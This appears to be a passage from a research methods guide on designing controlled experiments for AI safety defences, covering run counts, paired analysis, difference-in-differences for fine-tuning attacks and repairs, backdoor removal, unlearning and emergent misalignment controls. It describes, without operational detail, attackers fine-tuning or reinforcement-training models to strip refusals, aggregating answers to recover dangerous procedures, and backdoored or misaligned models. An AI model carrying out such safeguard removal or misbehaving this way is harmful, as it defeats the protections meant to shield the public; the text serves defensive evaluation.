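A defended model and its control normally start from the same checkpoint, so that checkpoint's weaknesses affect both, but they still limit how far the result generalises. Among 91 jailbreak templates, the same one was the most effective against both models in 67% of pairs that shared a base model, but in only 27% of pairs from separate pretraining runs on the same data. A defence that holds against the strongest attack on one checkpoint may therefore face a different strongest attack on another.

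### Why more prompts cannot replace more runs

Suppose each arm has $n$ runs, and every model gives $K$ answers to each of the same $m$ prompts. The standard error of the difference between the arms is then approximately

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_R^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_P^2}{m} + \frac{2\sigma_A^2}{nmK}}$$

Here $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation between runs of one recipe, $\sigma_P$ measures how much the defence's effect varies from prompt to prompt, and $\sigma_A$ measures the randomness of single answers. The formula omits variation specific to a particular run on a particular prompt, which also averages out over many prompts. Adding prompts shrinks the second and third terms but not the first, so with one run per arm the standard error cannot fall below $1.41\,\sigma_R$.

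One run per arm also gives no way to estimate $\sigma_R$, so a difference between the two scores could come from the defence or from the seeds. Scoring more prompts cannot show which, because all of one model's answers come from the same run. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) uses the term "inflating the units of analysis" for the error of counting observations within each subject as if they were separate subjects. In a fine-tuning experiment, the training run is the subject and the model's answers are the observations within it.

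Fraser and colleagues' five runs had a range of 0.09, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.039 if the results are normally distributed, since the range of five normal draws averages 2.33 standard deviations. Suppose an experimenter trains two models by this recipe, calls one of them "defended", and tests the difference as if the 440 prompts were the sample. The test should find a significant difference 5% of the time, but it will find one about 31% of the time. With 4,400 prompts the figure rises to about 70%, because the test's margin of error shrinks while the gap between the two runs remains.

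A large test set can establish that one particular model is safer than another. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes claims about an artifact, meaning one set of trained weights, from claims about the procedure that produced it. A company choosing between two finished models needs only a claim about the artifacts, but the claim that a defence works is about the procedure.

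### Calculating the number of runs

The simplest analysis reduces each run to one number, its average score over all prompts, and treats those numbers as the data. If $\sigma$ is their standard deviation within each arm, the standard error of the difference between the arms' averages is

$$\text{SE} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

With $\sigma = 0.039$ and one run per arm, the standard error is 0.055, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about ±0.11. This margin treats the standard deviation as known, although it has to come from another experiment. With five runs per arm, the standard error falls to 0.025. The experimenter can now estimate the standard deviation from these runs, but an estimate from ten runs is rough, so the multiplier rises to 2.31 and the margin is about ±0.06.

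To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs approximately

$$n = \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

For a difference of 0.04, that gives $15.7 \times 0.039^2 / 0.04^2 \approx 15$ runs per arm.

This is the noisiest case Fraser and colleagues reported, and picking the largest of many ranges exaggerates the noise. They had twenty combinations, from two models, two datasets and five epochs. If all twenty were equally noisy and independent, the largest range would typically be about four standard deviations, so the standard deviation would be about 0.022. The epochs of one run are not independent, so the true standard deviation is probably between 0.022 and 0.039.

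Chang and colleagues' results suggest a similar lower value. They report that a single model's non-refusal rate typically lies 3.44 points from the average for its pretraining data. They attribute about three eighths of the squared error to the safety-training seed, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 2.1 points (0.021) between runs from one base model. Random variation between answers adds little to this figure, because every model gave 20 answers to each of more than 3,000 prompts.

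The table shows the number of runs needed per arm under the two estimates, with a small correction because the standard deviation is estimated from the same runs.

| True difference | Runs per arm, standard deviation 0.021 | Runs per arm, standard deviation 0.039 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.04 | 6 | 16 |
| 0.02 | 19 | 61 |

Three or four runs per arm are enough for a defence that lowers harmful compliance by ten points. Confirming a two-point gain takes 61 runs per arm, which few experimenters will do, so published claims of such small gains rarely have adequate support. The eight seeds in the customer-service example would detect a difference of 0.04 under the lower estimate, but would often miss it under the higher one.

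Small pilot studies give unreliable estimates of the standard deviation. An estimate from three runs can easily be half the true value, or one and a half times it, and the required number of runs depends on the square of the standard deviation. Planning with a value from the upper end of the range found in similar experiments is safer.

#### Pairing

Experimenters can reduce the number of runs if each defended run has a natural partner in the control arm. They then analyse the $n$ differences between partners, whose average has a standard error of

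$$\text{SE} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{n}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between partners' scores. If $\rho$ is 0.5, pairing cuts the variance of the estimate in half.

Paired runs usually share a seed, and with it the batch order and the initial adapter weights. It is unclear how much this correlates their results. Chang and colleagues repeated the pretraining of one base model from its original seed, then gave the copies the same safety training as the original. Across copies, per-prompt non-refusal rates correlated at 0.844, much closer to the 0.814 for different pretraining seeds than to the 0.985 for models built on one base model. Tiny numerical differences had evidently grown over the long pretraining run. Fine-tuning is much shorter, so a shared seed may have more influence, but the defence also makes the two runs differ.

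Pairing can widen the margin of error in small experiments, because five differences give a less precise estimate of the spread than ten separate scores. The multiplier is therefore 2.78 instead of 2.31. With five runs per arm, pairing narrows the margin only if $\rho$ is above about 0.3. The experimenter should choose between the paired and unpaired analysis before seeing the results, since picking the more favourable one afterwards adds false positives.

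Sharing a starting checkpoint is a more dependable basis for pairing. To claim that a defence works on models in general, an experimenter needs several starting checkpoints, with a defended model and a control trained from each. The number of independent units is the number of checkpoints, so ten seeds from one checkpoint still count as one unit. Pairing matters here because base models differ so much. In Chang and colleagues' data, a single score varies by 3.44 points when the base model varies, compared with about 2.1 when it is fixed.

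Both arms should also answer the same prompts. A request that is hard to refuse then raises harmful compliance in both arms, and its difficulty cancels in the difference. According to Miller, this reduces the variance of the difference by twice the covariance between the two models' scores, divided by the number of questions. He says the reduction is a third when the scores have a correlation of 0.5, but his formula gives a half. His sample-size example also uses a third, so it gives 969 as the number of questions needed to detect a three-point difference, when the corrected number is 727.

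*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports that two typical models tested separately on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant. Comparing them problem by problem and averaging repeated answers lowers that threshold to between two and four points. The paper also finds that random variation in the answers usually adds more noise to such comparisons than the choice of questions, so sampling more answers per prompt can help more than expected. These thresholds apply to two finished models and don't account for the additional variation between training runs.

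### Testing the difference between the arms

Testing each arm against the starting model does not show whether the defence made a difference, because neither test compares the defended model with the control. Researchers often conclude that it did when the defended model improves significantly and the control does not.

*Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups* (Bland and Altman, 2011) discusses a trial of an "anti-ageing" skin cream that made this error. Wrinkles improved significantly in the group using the cream (p = 0.013) but not in the group using the same cream without its active ingredient (p = 0.11). The difference between the two groups was not significant.

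They also calculated how often the error produces a false result. Suppose the treatment adds nothing and each group has a probability $P$ of showing a significant change from its starting point. The probability that exactly one group does so is

$$2P(1-P)$$

which reaches 50% when $P$ is one half. In a simulation of 10,000 trials without any difference between the treatments, 37.1% had one significant group and one non-significant group. In about half of such cases the significant group will be the treated one, so a useless defence can appear to succeed in up to a quarter of experiments. The risk is serious for fine-tuning, because ordinary training often changes the score by itself.

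Even a large gap between two p-values can be noise. The blog post *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) compares a p-value of 0.005, which most researchers would call strong evidence, with one of 0.2, which they would dismiss. These correspond to results 2.81 and 1.28 standard errors from zero. If the two experiments are equally precise, the difference between their results is only 1.08 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.28.

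The right test compares the arms directly. The experimenter averages the scores of the answers to each prompt, then averages over prompts to get one score per run, and applies a two-sample t-test to the run scores. Welch's t-test allows one arm to be more variable than the other, which is likely if the defence makes training less stable. When both arms start from the same checkpoint, subtracting its score from every run's score doesn't change the test result.

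The result should include a confidence interval as well as a p-value. If the defended arm's attack success rate is 3 percentage points lower, with a margin of ±6 points, the defence may have lowered the rate by as much as 9 points or raised it by as much as 3. That result doesn't justify calling the defence either effective or ineffective.

#### Covering prompts as well as runs

The t-test on run averages treats the prompts as fixed, so its result applies only to that test set. To support a claim about harmful requests more widely, researchers can use the Multi-Bootstrap, a method from Sellam and colleagues. It draws new sets of runs and prompts from the existing ones, separately and with repeats allowed, then calculates the difference between the arms. It repeats this many times, and the spread of the results reflects the uncertainty from both runs and prompts. In a paired design, it draws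 each defended run together with its partner. The intervals tend to be too narrow when there are only a few runs, so with five per arm the t-test is a useful check.

Pooling every answer into one large sample would be wrong. Five models answering 440 prompts produce 2,200 answers, but models from the same starting checkpoint tend to fail on the same prompts (the correlation is 0.984). The extra answers therefore give new information about the runs but very little about other prompts.

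Prompts can also be related to each other. Chang and colleagues used 1,212 jailbreak prompts that combine 300 harmful requests with 91 templates. A model that is weak against one template may fail on every prompt that uses it, so these prompts provide much less information than 1,212 unrelated ones. Miller recommends calculating the standard error by cluster, treating each group of related questions as a unit. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, this made the standard error three times as large. The equivalent with the Multi-Bootstrap is to draw whole groups of prompts. For jailbreak prompts, this should be done for both requests and templates, since each prompt combines one of each.

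### Fixing the analysis in advance

A fine-tuning experiment offers many ways to find a favourable result. The experimenter may have five epochs, several judges and half a dozen safety measures to choose from, and can always train another seed. Before the final runs, they should write down the main measure, the prompts, the judge, the checkpoint, the number of runs, the statistical test, and a rule for runs that crash or produce incoherent text.

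Adding seeds until the result becomes significant is a form of selection. Testing all the data so far after each of five equal batches of runs, and stopping at the first significant result, raises the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 14%. If the budget allows for more runs later, the plan should state when the tests will happen and use a stricter threshold for each.

Researchers can still explore the data, as long as they report which results came from exploration. Chang and colleagues fixed their predictions and the rules for interpreting them before each experiment. They later grouped attack templates by the size of their lead, and stated that they had chosen this grouping after seeing the data.

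### When only one run per arm is affordable

Researchers often can't afford to repeat runs with large models or expensive defences. A single pair of runs is still worth reporting, but the claim should only be that this defended model scored better than this control model. Any interval calculated from the prompts should be labelled as such. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, whose benchmark uses one seed per combination of model and dataset, states that its intervals do not capture the full variation between runs.

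The experimenter can then compare the result with the run-to-run variation in similar published work. With one run per arm, the two estimates above imply a margin of ±0.06 or ±0.11 (6 or 11 points). These margins are only a rough guide for other models and tests. The 28.66-point reduction in jailbreaks that Cheung and Yang found on Llama, relative to generic warmth training, far exceeds both margins. The reductions on the other three models, between 7.67 and 9.34 points, exceed only the smaller margin.

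If the defence takes much more compute than ordinary fine-tuning, repeating only the control helps. With one defended run and $n$ control runs, the standard error of the difference is $\sigma\sqrt{1+1/n}$. With five control runs and a standard deviation of 0.039, the margin is about ±0.12. This is no narrower than the margin for a single pair, but the standard deviation now comes from the experiment itself rather than from someone else's experiment. The method assumes that the defended arm varies as much as the control, which cannot be checked with a single defended run. If both kinds of run take the same compute, it is better to split six runs into three of each, which gives a margin of about ±0.09.

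A report should include every repeated training run, even one made for another purpose. Akram and colleagues had trained their default configuration a second time for a separate set of tests. They published both results, used the gap between them as an estimate of the noise, and described the differences between their defences as an observed pattern that their experiment was too small to confirm. They also estimated that about forty prompts per arm would be enough to distinguish refusal rates of 50% and 20%. That many prompts would handle the noise from prompts and answers, but distinguishing the defences would still take more training runs.

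## When fine-tuning is the attack or the repair

The experiments so far used fine-tuning to add the defence. Many claims about defences concern what happens when someone else fine-tunes the model later. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can fine-tune away its refusals, a customer can weaken them by accident, and an attacker whose copy gives bad answers can train it to give better ones. If a defended model still refuses 40% of harmful requests after such training, the defence may be responsible, or the training may have been too weak to remove even an undefended model's refusals. To find out which, the experimenter has to put an undefended model through the same training.

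### The four-cell design

This gives four scores:

| | Before the later training | After the later training |
|---|---|---|
| Defended model | $D_0$ | $D_1$ |
| Undefended model | $U_0$ | $U_1$ |

The gap $D_0 - U_0$ is the defence's effect before the later training, and $D_1 - U_1$ is its effect afterwards. The difference in differences is the change in the defended model minus the change in the undefended one, which is also the second gap minus the first:

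$$(D_1 - D_0) - (U_1 - U_0) = (D_1 - U_1) - (D_0 - U_0)$$

Suppose a fine-tuning attack raises the attack success rate from 5% to 60% in the defended model and from 20% to 80% in the undefended one. The defence lowers the rate by 15 percentage points before the attack and by 20 points after it. The difference in differences is $55 - 60 = -5$, so the attack raises the rate by five points less in the defended model.

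Now suppose a longer attack takes both models to 85%. The gap afterwards is zero, so the defence no longer protects the model. The difference in differences is $80 - 65 = +15$. This is the 15-point advantage that the attack erased, not a sign that the defence made the attacked model worse. To show that a defence still works after an attack, an experimenter needs the gap afterwards, because the difference in differences measures only how much the attack changed the defence's effect.

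Economists mainly use difference in differences to compare groups that already differed before a policy began, assuming that both would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Fine-tuning experiments seldom need that assumption. If both models come from the same checkpoint and differ only in the tested component, the starting gap between them is an effect of the defence, and subtracting it would remove part of that effect. This requires the undefended model to be a matched control, not the untouched starting model.

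The difference in differences can also be noisier. If scores vary between runs with standard deviation $\sigma$ both before and after the later training, and $r$ is the correlation between a run's two scores, the change in a run's score has variance

$$2\sigma^2(1-r)$$

This is smaller than $\sigma^2$, the variance of the final score alone, only if $r$ is above 0.5. A long attack may erase most of the earlier differences between runs, which would make $r$ small. In either analysis, an independent run covers the whole sequence, from the defence training to the end of the attack. Attacking one defended checkpoint five times measures variation from the attack but not from the defence training.

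### When the two models start at different levels

The choice between the two measures matters most when the starting gap is large. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) examines this problem in image classifiers with backdoors. These classifiers behave normally unless an image contains a hidden pattern, in which case they give the label an attacker chose. Fine-tuning on clean images can remove the backdoor, and benchmarks report the resulting loss of ordinary accuracy as a side effect of the removal.

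For each poisoned classifier, Xu and colleagues trained a second one with the same recipe and seed but at most ten poisoned images, too few to install the backdoor. They then applied the same repair to both. Their reported averages for one attack, over eleven seeds, imply these accuracies in percent. SAU is a more elaborate repair method.

| | Before repair | After plain fine-tuning | After SAU |
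|---|---|---|---|
| Twin without the backdoor | 93.71 | 93.58 | 91.01 |
| Poisoned classifier | 91.65 | 90.64 | 90.26 |
| Gap | 2.06 | 2.94 | 0.75 |

SAU lowered the poisoned classifier's accuracy by 1.39 points, which a benchmark would report as the effect of removing the backdoor. But it lowered the twin's accuracy by 2.70 points, although the twin had no backdoor. After SAU, the poisoned classifier is still 0.75 points less accurate than its twin, so poisoning appears to have reduced accuracy. Yet the difference in differences is −1.31 points, so the repair appears to have reduced accuracy less on the poisoned classifier. Both results are correct, because the poisoned classifier started with lower accuracy and had less to lose. Xu and colleagues report both figures and attribute neither to the removal of the backdoor, since the answer depends on how the starting gap arose.

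They also traced one source of such gaps to a configuration error. For three of the sixteen attacks in a widely used benchmark, the settings never lowered the learning rate. This left the classifiers undertrained, so fine-tuning raised accuracy even in those without a backdoor. For one of these attacks, three repair methods raised the twin's accuracy by an average of 1.84 points. When Xu and colleagues corrected the learning-rate schedule and changed nothing else, the same repairs lowered it by 0.78 points. Such cases had been part of the evidence for claims that two published defences removed backdoors without losing accuracy.

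Plain fine-tuning brought most of the low-starting classifiers to about the same accuracy, regardless of where they started. When later training evens out accuracy in this way, the difference in differences is roughly the starting gap with its sign reversed, and contains little other information. The figures come from small image classifiers and may not carry over to language models, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

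### Harmless training as a repair

Russinovich's defence, the subject of the earlier marker experiment, trains an open-weight model to give fluent, wrong answers once an attacker removes its refusals. An attacker who suspects this might try to restore the correct answers by training the model on accurate text about harmless subjects. Russinovich tested this repair on Qwen3-14B. He edited the weights of the defended and original models to remove their refusals, then fine-tuned both with LoRA on long, correct answers to harmless questions.

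The main outcome was the share of answers to dangerous technical requests that contained a fatal flaw. A judge model checked three to seven critical details in each answer and scored the weakest one. A flaw counted as fatal if the procedure would fail as written and a layperson would not know why. The table gives these shares. The undefended model's two later values follow from the gaps Russinovich reports.

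| | No repair | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defended model | 0.834 | 0.603 | 0.424 |
| Undefended control | 0.204 | 0.438 | 0.341 |
| Gap | 0.630 | 0.165 | 0.083 |

Read alone, the first row suggests that the repair removed about half of the flaws and left the other half as the defence's remaining effect. The second row rules this out, because the same training introduced flaws into a model that had never had the defence. Over the first 300 steps the gap shrank by 0.465. The defended model's improvement accounts for 0.231 of this and the control's deterioration for 0.234. Over all 3,000 steps, the difference in differences is

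$$(0.424 - 0.834) - (0.341 - 0.204) = -0.410 - 0.137 = -0.547$$

so a quarter of the narrowing came from the control getting worse.

The repaired defended model can also be compared with the undefended model that had no repair. It has fatal flaws in 0.220 more of its answers, and the control splits this figure in two:

$$\underbrace{0.424 - 0.204}_{0.220} = \underbrace{(0.424 - 0.341)}_{0.083,\ \text{defence}} + \underbrace{(0.341 - 0.204)}_{0.137,\ \text{training damage}}$$

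The right number depends on the question. An attacker with an undefended model has no reason to repair it, so a developer deciding whether to release the defended version should compare a repaired defended model with an unrepaired undefended one. On that comparison, the defence leaves the attacker with about twice as many fatally flawed answers. The 0.137 of training damage belongs in this total because the attacker would run the repair only on a defended model.

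To test whether the trained behaviour survives the repair, a researcher needs to hold the repair constant. Doing so gives an estimate of 0.083, with a 95% interval from 0.046 to 0.121. Attributing the full 0.220 to surviving behaviour would overstate it more than twofold.

The larger figure is also less robust, because it assumes that the attacker's training does as much damage as Russinovich's did. An attacker who found a less damaging training method could avoid much of the 0.137. The defended model's share was still falling at 3,000 steps, so further training might reduce the 0.083 as well.

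The control also helped interpret a failed repair. A version of the repair that trained on short answers broke the format of both models' responses. If the experiment had applied it only to the defended model, the failure could have looked like resistance to repair.

#### Fewer fatal errors, but vaguer answers

The attacker's repair training reduced fatal flaws from 0.834 to 0.424 but restored none of the correct content. Russinovich also measured the share of critical details that each answer states correctly. Without repair, this share was 0.516 in the undefended model and 0.163 in the defended one. After 300 and 3,000 steps of repair, it was 0.156 and 0.160 in the defended model. The training had replaced confident errors with omissions and hedges, which the judge did not count as fatal.

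Another test combined many answers to the same request by taking the most common value for each detail, which an attacker could do without knowing which answers were right. With the undefended model and no repair, this method produced a complete, correct procedure for 18 of 24 requests. After the longer repair, it succeeded on five requests with the defended model and on the same five with the control. The training therefore accounts for the whole drop from 18 to five, and the defence has no remaining effect of its own on this outcome.

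The repair also reduced the model's accuracy on harmless questions about laboratory protocols, from 0.410 to 0.346 after 300 steps and 0.359 after 3,000. This drop makes it more plausible that the control's extra flaws came from a general loss of accuracy.

### Training on another model's answers

Harmless data contains none of the information that the defended model gets wrong. Russinovich next supplied such information by fine-tuning the defended model and the control on answers to 100 dangerous requests from public test sets. The answers came from a model from another family whose refusals had already been removed, and he did not check them. In a third condition, that model rewrote its answers to make critical details false. This false set had only 80 examples because the other 20 answers contained too little technical content to falsify.

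| Later training | Correct details, defended | Correct details, control | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.163 | 0.526 | −0.363 |
| Other model's answers | 0.380 | 0.379 | +0.001 |
| Falsified answers | 0.148 | 0.161 | −0.013 |

(The undefended model's starting share is 0.526 here and 0.516 in the experiment with harmless data.)

Training on the other model's answers more than doubled the share of correct details in the defended model and lowered it in the control. Both converged at 0.38, much as the classifiers converged under fine-tuning. The defended model still scores 0.146 lower than an undefended model without repair, and its answers are fully usable 6.8% of the time, compared with 15.4%. These figures matter to an attacker, but the control falls just as far short, so the remaining deficit comes from the quality of the supplied answers and no longer from the defence.

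Training on the falsified data would have left any model in much the same state, with or without the defence. The defended model's share of fatally flawed answers rose from 0.834 to 0.867, and the control's rose from 0.204 to 0.840. Without the control, the defended model's result could be mistaken for evidence that the defence had withstood a repair attempt.

The rewritten answers in the false set kept the topic, structure and confident tone but repaired nothing, so the repair depended on the information in the answers. Without this set, one could also have argued that any training on dangerous requests weakens the defence by teaching the model to answer them in a certain style. The slightly smaller dataset is unlikely to explain such a large difference, since the false answers changed the control a great deal.

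### Reinforcement learning as the attack

Refusals can be removed by fine-tuning on fixed answers or by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, a judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Russinovich rewarded the model for complying with the request, whether or not the answer was correct. This training began from the released models, which refuse dangerous requests and so give no details to check. The flaw rate therefore has no meaningful value before training, and the natural comparison is the gap afterwards.

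The defended model gave fatally flawed answers 64.7% of the time on requests from its defence training and 62.5% on new ones. When the attack changed all the weights instead of training an adapter, the rates were 54.3% and 53.0%. The attack's reinforcement learning does not explain these flaws. Reinforcement learning can damage a model, but the same kind of training left the undefended controls fluent, with flaw rates of 6.6% and 8.1%. The smallest difference between a defended and an undefended rate is about 45 percentage points.

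In the harmless repair, by contrast, 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning more than doubled the control's flaw rate. Each kind of later training needs its own control, because an experimenter who ran only one and applied its result to both cases would have been badly wrong about one of them.

A second version of the attack added a reward for answers that agreed with each other, on the theory that correct details recur more often than invented ones. Flaws in the defended model fell to 26.1% on the defence-training requests and 32.1% on new ones, compared with between 9.1% and 11.5% in the control on new requests. Subtracting the control's higher figure leaves a gap of about 21 points on new requests. But the agreement reward never exceeded 0.025, so this was a weak test of the idea. The defended model also refused between 26% and 32% of requests, while the control refused between 2% and 6%, so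 the same attack procedure had succeeded less fully on the defended model.

### How much rests on the judge

All the repair results come from one model, two training lengths and one LoRA recipe. The intervals come from resampling prompts, so they do not cover variation between training runs. In the noisier experiments described earlier, two runs of one recipe can differ by chance by about as much as the 0.083 gap, but not by as much as the initial gap of 0.630.

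The automated judge, GPT-4.1, is a further source of doubt. In a blinded audit, an expert confirmed 85.7% of its fatal verdicts but also found fatal flaws in 40.4% of the answers that it had passed. If these error rates applied equally to both models, a flaw rate of $p$ according to the judge would correspond to

$$0.857\,p + 0.404\,(1-p) = 0.404 + 0.453\,p$$

Every gap would then shrink to 45% of its reported size, the initial one from 0.630 to about 0.29 and the final one from 0.083 to about 0.04. Russinovich likewise concludes that applying the expert's standards would roughly halve the defence's estimated effect in his main results.

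However, the judge's error rates seem to differ between undefended and defended models. Among the answers the expert considered flawed, the judge missed 17 of 22 from undefended models and only 6 of 39 from defended ones, which would exaggerate the gap further. Small gaps are especially vulnerable to this bias. If both repaired models gave flawed answers half the time, a judge that caught 85% of the flaws in one and 68% in the other would produce a gap of 0.085. The judge's error rates may well be more similar for the repaired models than for the unrepaired ones, which would reduce the bias, but only a blinded audit of the repaired models' answers could establish this.

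The judge's bias matters less for the comparison of correct details after training on the other model's answers, because the two shares are almost identical. A bias could have hidden a real difference only by cancelling it almost exactly.

### The same attack, or the worst attack on each model?

In Russinovich's repair experiments, both models receive the same training. *TamperBench* instead searches for the most damaging attack on each model separately. For most of its nine attacks, it tries 40 combinations of learning rate, number of steps and other settings. It keeps the combination that produces the most harmful answers, excluding any that degrade the model's general ability by cutting its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by more than 10%.

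The experimenter now holds the search procedure constant across the two models instead of the learning rate. Xu and colleagues make a similar distinction for repairs that run only when a detector finds a backdoor: the policy is the same for both models, even if it leaves one of them unchanged. Comparing the worst attack on each model suits a developer deciding whether to release a model, because a real attacker would adapt to it. A fixed attack is better for studying how the defence changes the course of one particular kind of training, but it can make the defence look stronger than it is if the attack's settings happen to suit only the undefended model.

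Most defences did little under the worst attacks in *TamperBench*, which scores harmfulness from 0 to 1 and averages over attacks with harmful intent. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the undefended model scored 0.85 and a version trained with TAR scored 0.79. Booster, SDD and two other defences were within 0.04 of the undefended model. Another defended version, whose weights the defence's developers had published, scored 0.26 after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model, but did no better after malicious fine-tuning. A defence can therefore help against accidental damage and fail against an attacker, so a claim about both needs separate results for harmless and malicious fine-tuning.

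The strength of the attack also matters. With the attack limited to 64 steps and 2% harmful data, tuning Booster's settings reduced Qwen3-8B's score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, every tested configuration of Booster and TAR scored at least 0.82.

The 10% limit on lost ability is relative to each model's own starting score, so the models can still differ in ability. TAR's published checkpoint lowered the harmfulness of the worst attack by 0.12, but it scored 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Lost ability could explain part of the lower harmfulness, but probably not all of it, because the attacked TAR model also refused 38% of requests on average, compared with 10% for the undefended one.

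For one defence, CTRL, the benchmark includes a matched control as well as an undefended baseline. CTRL rewrites training data so that a model learns safer answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored only about 0.08 on MMLU-Pro after training with it. The experimenters then fine-tuned the same model on the same mixture of datasets without CTRL's rewriting. Both models failed by repeating answers from the examples in the prompt, and the control scored 0.03 when the experimenters removed those examples. The loss of ability therefore came from the data or the training settings, not from CTRL's rewriting.

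#### Measuring during the attack

A four-cell table shows results from only one point after the attack begins. *TAMPERTEST* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) notes that a model that stays safe for 400 steps and then collapses is harder to attack than one that fails at step 50, though both may finish in the same state. It therefore tests each model every 100 steps during 500 steps of harmful fine-tuning. Each test's score is safety (the error rate on questions about hazardous biology) multiplied by general accuracy, and the scores are averaged over the attack.

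Their comparison of defences also uses an unmatched baseline. Llama 3 8B with a defence called latent adversarial training scored 0.321, while the undefended baseline, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 0.316. Llama 3.1 is a later release with different training, so the difference of 0.005 could come from the release, the defence or noise in the 100-question tests. Running the undefended Llama 3 8B through the same attack would rule out the release as an explanation.

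A single averaged score also hides how the gap between defended and undefended models changes during fine-tuning. Plotting the gap at each test would show whether the defence delays the damage or prevents it. In the harmless repair of Russinovich's model, for instance, most of the gap had disappeared by the first measurement, at 300 steps.

### Unlearning and the retrained reference model

Research on machine unlearning uses a different kind of control. Unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular training data, such as a person's private information or hazardous technical material, without retraining the model from scratch. The ideal result is the model that would have existed without that data. Researchers can sometimes train that model and use it as the reference.

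Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, built a benchmark for this purpose. They created 200 fictitious authors with 20 questions and answers about each. Because the authors do not exist, a model learns about them only through fine-tuning, so it takes little compute to produce a reference model that was not trained on some of them. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) describes the procedure. One model trains on all the authors and then unlearns 1%, 5% or 10% of them, while the reference trains only on the rest. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of scores could come from the same distribution, then compares the two models, and a high p-value counts as good forgetting.

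An undefended control shows what would have happened without the treatment, whereas a retrained reference shows what complete success would look like. Researchers therefore hope to find no difference between the treated model and the retrained reference. The p-value is an awkward measure of this, because a small or noisy test also produces a high one. A confidence interval for the difference would be more informative.

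The reference becomes part of a four-cell design when experimenters ask whether the deleted knowledge can return. They often test this by fine-tuning the unlearned model on a few related examples, which they call relearning. A large recovery suggests that the unlearning had only hidden the knowledge. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe a model whose accuracy on questions about hazardous biology fell from 64.4% to 29.9% after unlearning, then rose to 62.4% after training on five examples from outside the deleted set.

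However, relearning can also teach a model something new. Feng and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about some of the fictitious authors. Its accuracy improved significantly on questions about the other authors, whom it had never encountered. It could not have been recovering knowledge, so the questions must share patterns that help a model guess. In their experiments on hazardous biology, unlearned models tended to recover when scored on choosing the right letter, but not when scored on the probability of the answer's text. This was especially true after unlearning with NPO.

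The control for this is to give the retrained reference the same relearning. Let $A$ be accuracy on the deleted material. The evidence for hidden knowledge is the extra gain in the unlearned model:

$$(A_{\text{unlearned, after}} - A_{\text{unlearned, before}}) - (A_{\text{retrained, after}} - A_{\text{retrained, before}})$$

*UNO* (2025) applied this idea to models that generate images. It gave unlearned models and models retrained without the deleted class the same 50 updates on 20 examples, then measured how often each generated that class. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, every unlearned model produced the deleted digit less often than the retrained one. The unlearning went beyond removing the digit's influence and made the models resistant to learning it again. That may be good for safety, but it means they were not equivalent to a model that never saw the digit. Results differed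 sharply between datasets, and each came from a single attack run with 128 images per measurement.

Relearning has a complication similar to one in the repair experiments, because it may restore general ability instead of deleted knowledge. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that when Zephyr-7B was retrained after one unlearning method, it regained 16.5 percentage points on the deleted material, while its accuracy on general questions rose from 26.3% to 54.5%. The unlearning had badly damaged the model's general ability and the relearning partly restored it, which a score on the deleted material alone would not have shown.

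The starting gap also complicates comparisons, because a method that removes more knowledge leaves more to regain. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore saves a checkpoint after every epoch of unlearning, attacks them all, and compares pairs that had nearly the same accuracy on the deleted material before the attack. This is a form of matching on results, with the drawbacks described earlier. In these comparisons, the proposed method still allowed less recovery than the method without its new component. The experimenters also kept the damage to ordinary text prediction comparable, which makes it less likely that one model resisted relearning only because unlearning had damaged it more.

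## How a control can mislead, and the signs of it

An experimenter can match the data, the settings and the number of runs and still draw the wrong conclusion from a control. The control may have picked up behaviour that the test does not bring out, or the scoring may treat the two arms differently. Most of these failures leave a visible sign:

| Failure | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The control has learned the unwanted behaviour | It misbehaves on prompts that resemble its training data | Test both arms on such prompts |
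| The judge misreads damaged answers | Harmfulness rises with incoherence | Measure coherence and ability in both arms |
| Filtering removes different questions from each arm | The arms lose different shares of their answers | Compare only questions that count in both arms |
| The score has no room to move | The control is close to 0% or 100% | Change the test's difficulty and report raw differences |
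| Any training moves the score | The control moves nearly as far as the other arm | Subtract the control and add a second measure |
| The control does as well as the defended model | The arms do not differ | Check the starting score and the confidence interval |

### A control that is clean only on the standard questions

In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in an experiment with two controls. One trained the model on secure code. The other, called educational-insecure, kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users explicitly asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a security course. Neither control produced broad misalignment on the test questions. Betley and colleagues suggested that providing insecure code implies malicious intent when nobody asked for it, but not when the user requested it for a legitimate purpose.

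Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested the controls again. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each dataset for one epoch with seven seeds. They then asked the eight questions from the original experiment, such as how to make a quick buck, 100 times each. In a second condition they wrapped the same questions in wording like that of the educational requests: the user is preparing class materials and has a legitimate purpose. The shares of misaligned answers were:

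| Training data | Standard questions | With classroom wording |
|---|---|---|
| Secure code | Near zero | Near zero |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | Near zero | 7.1% |

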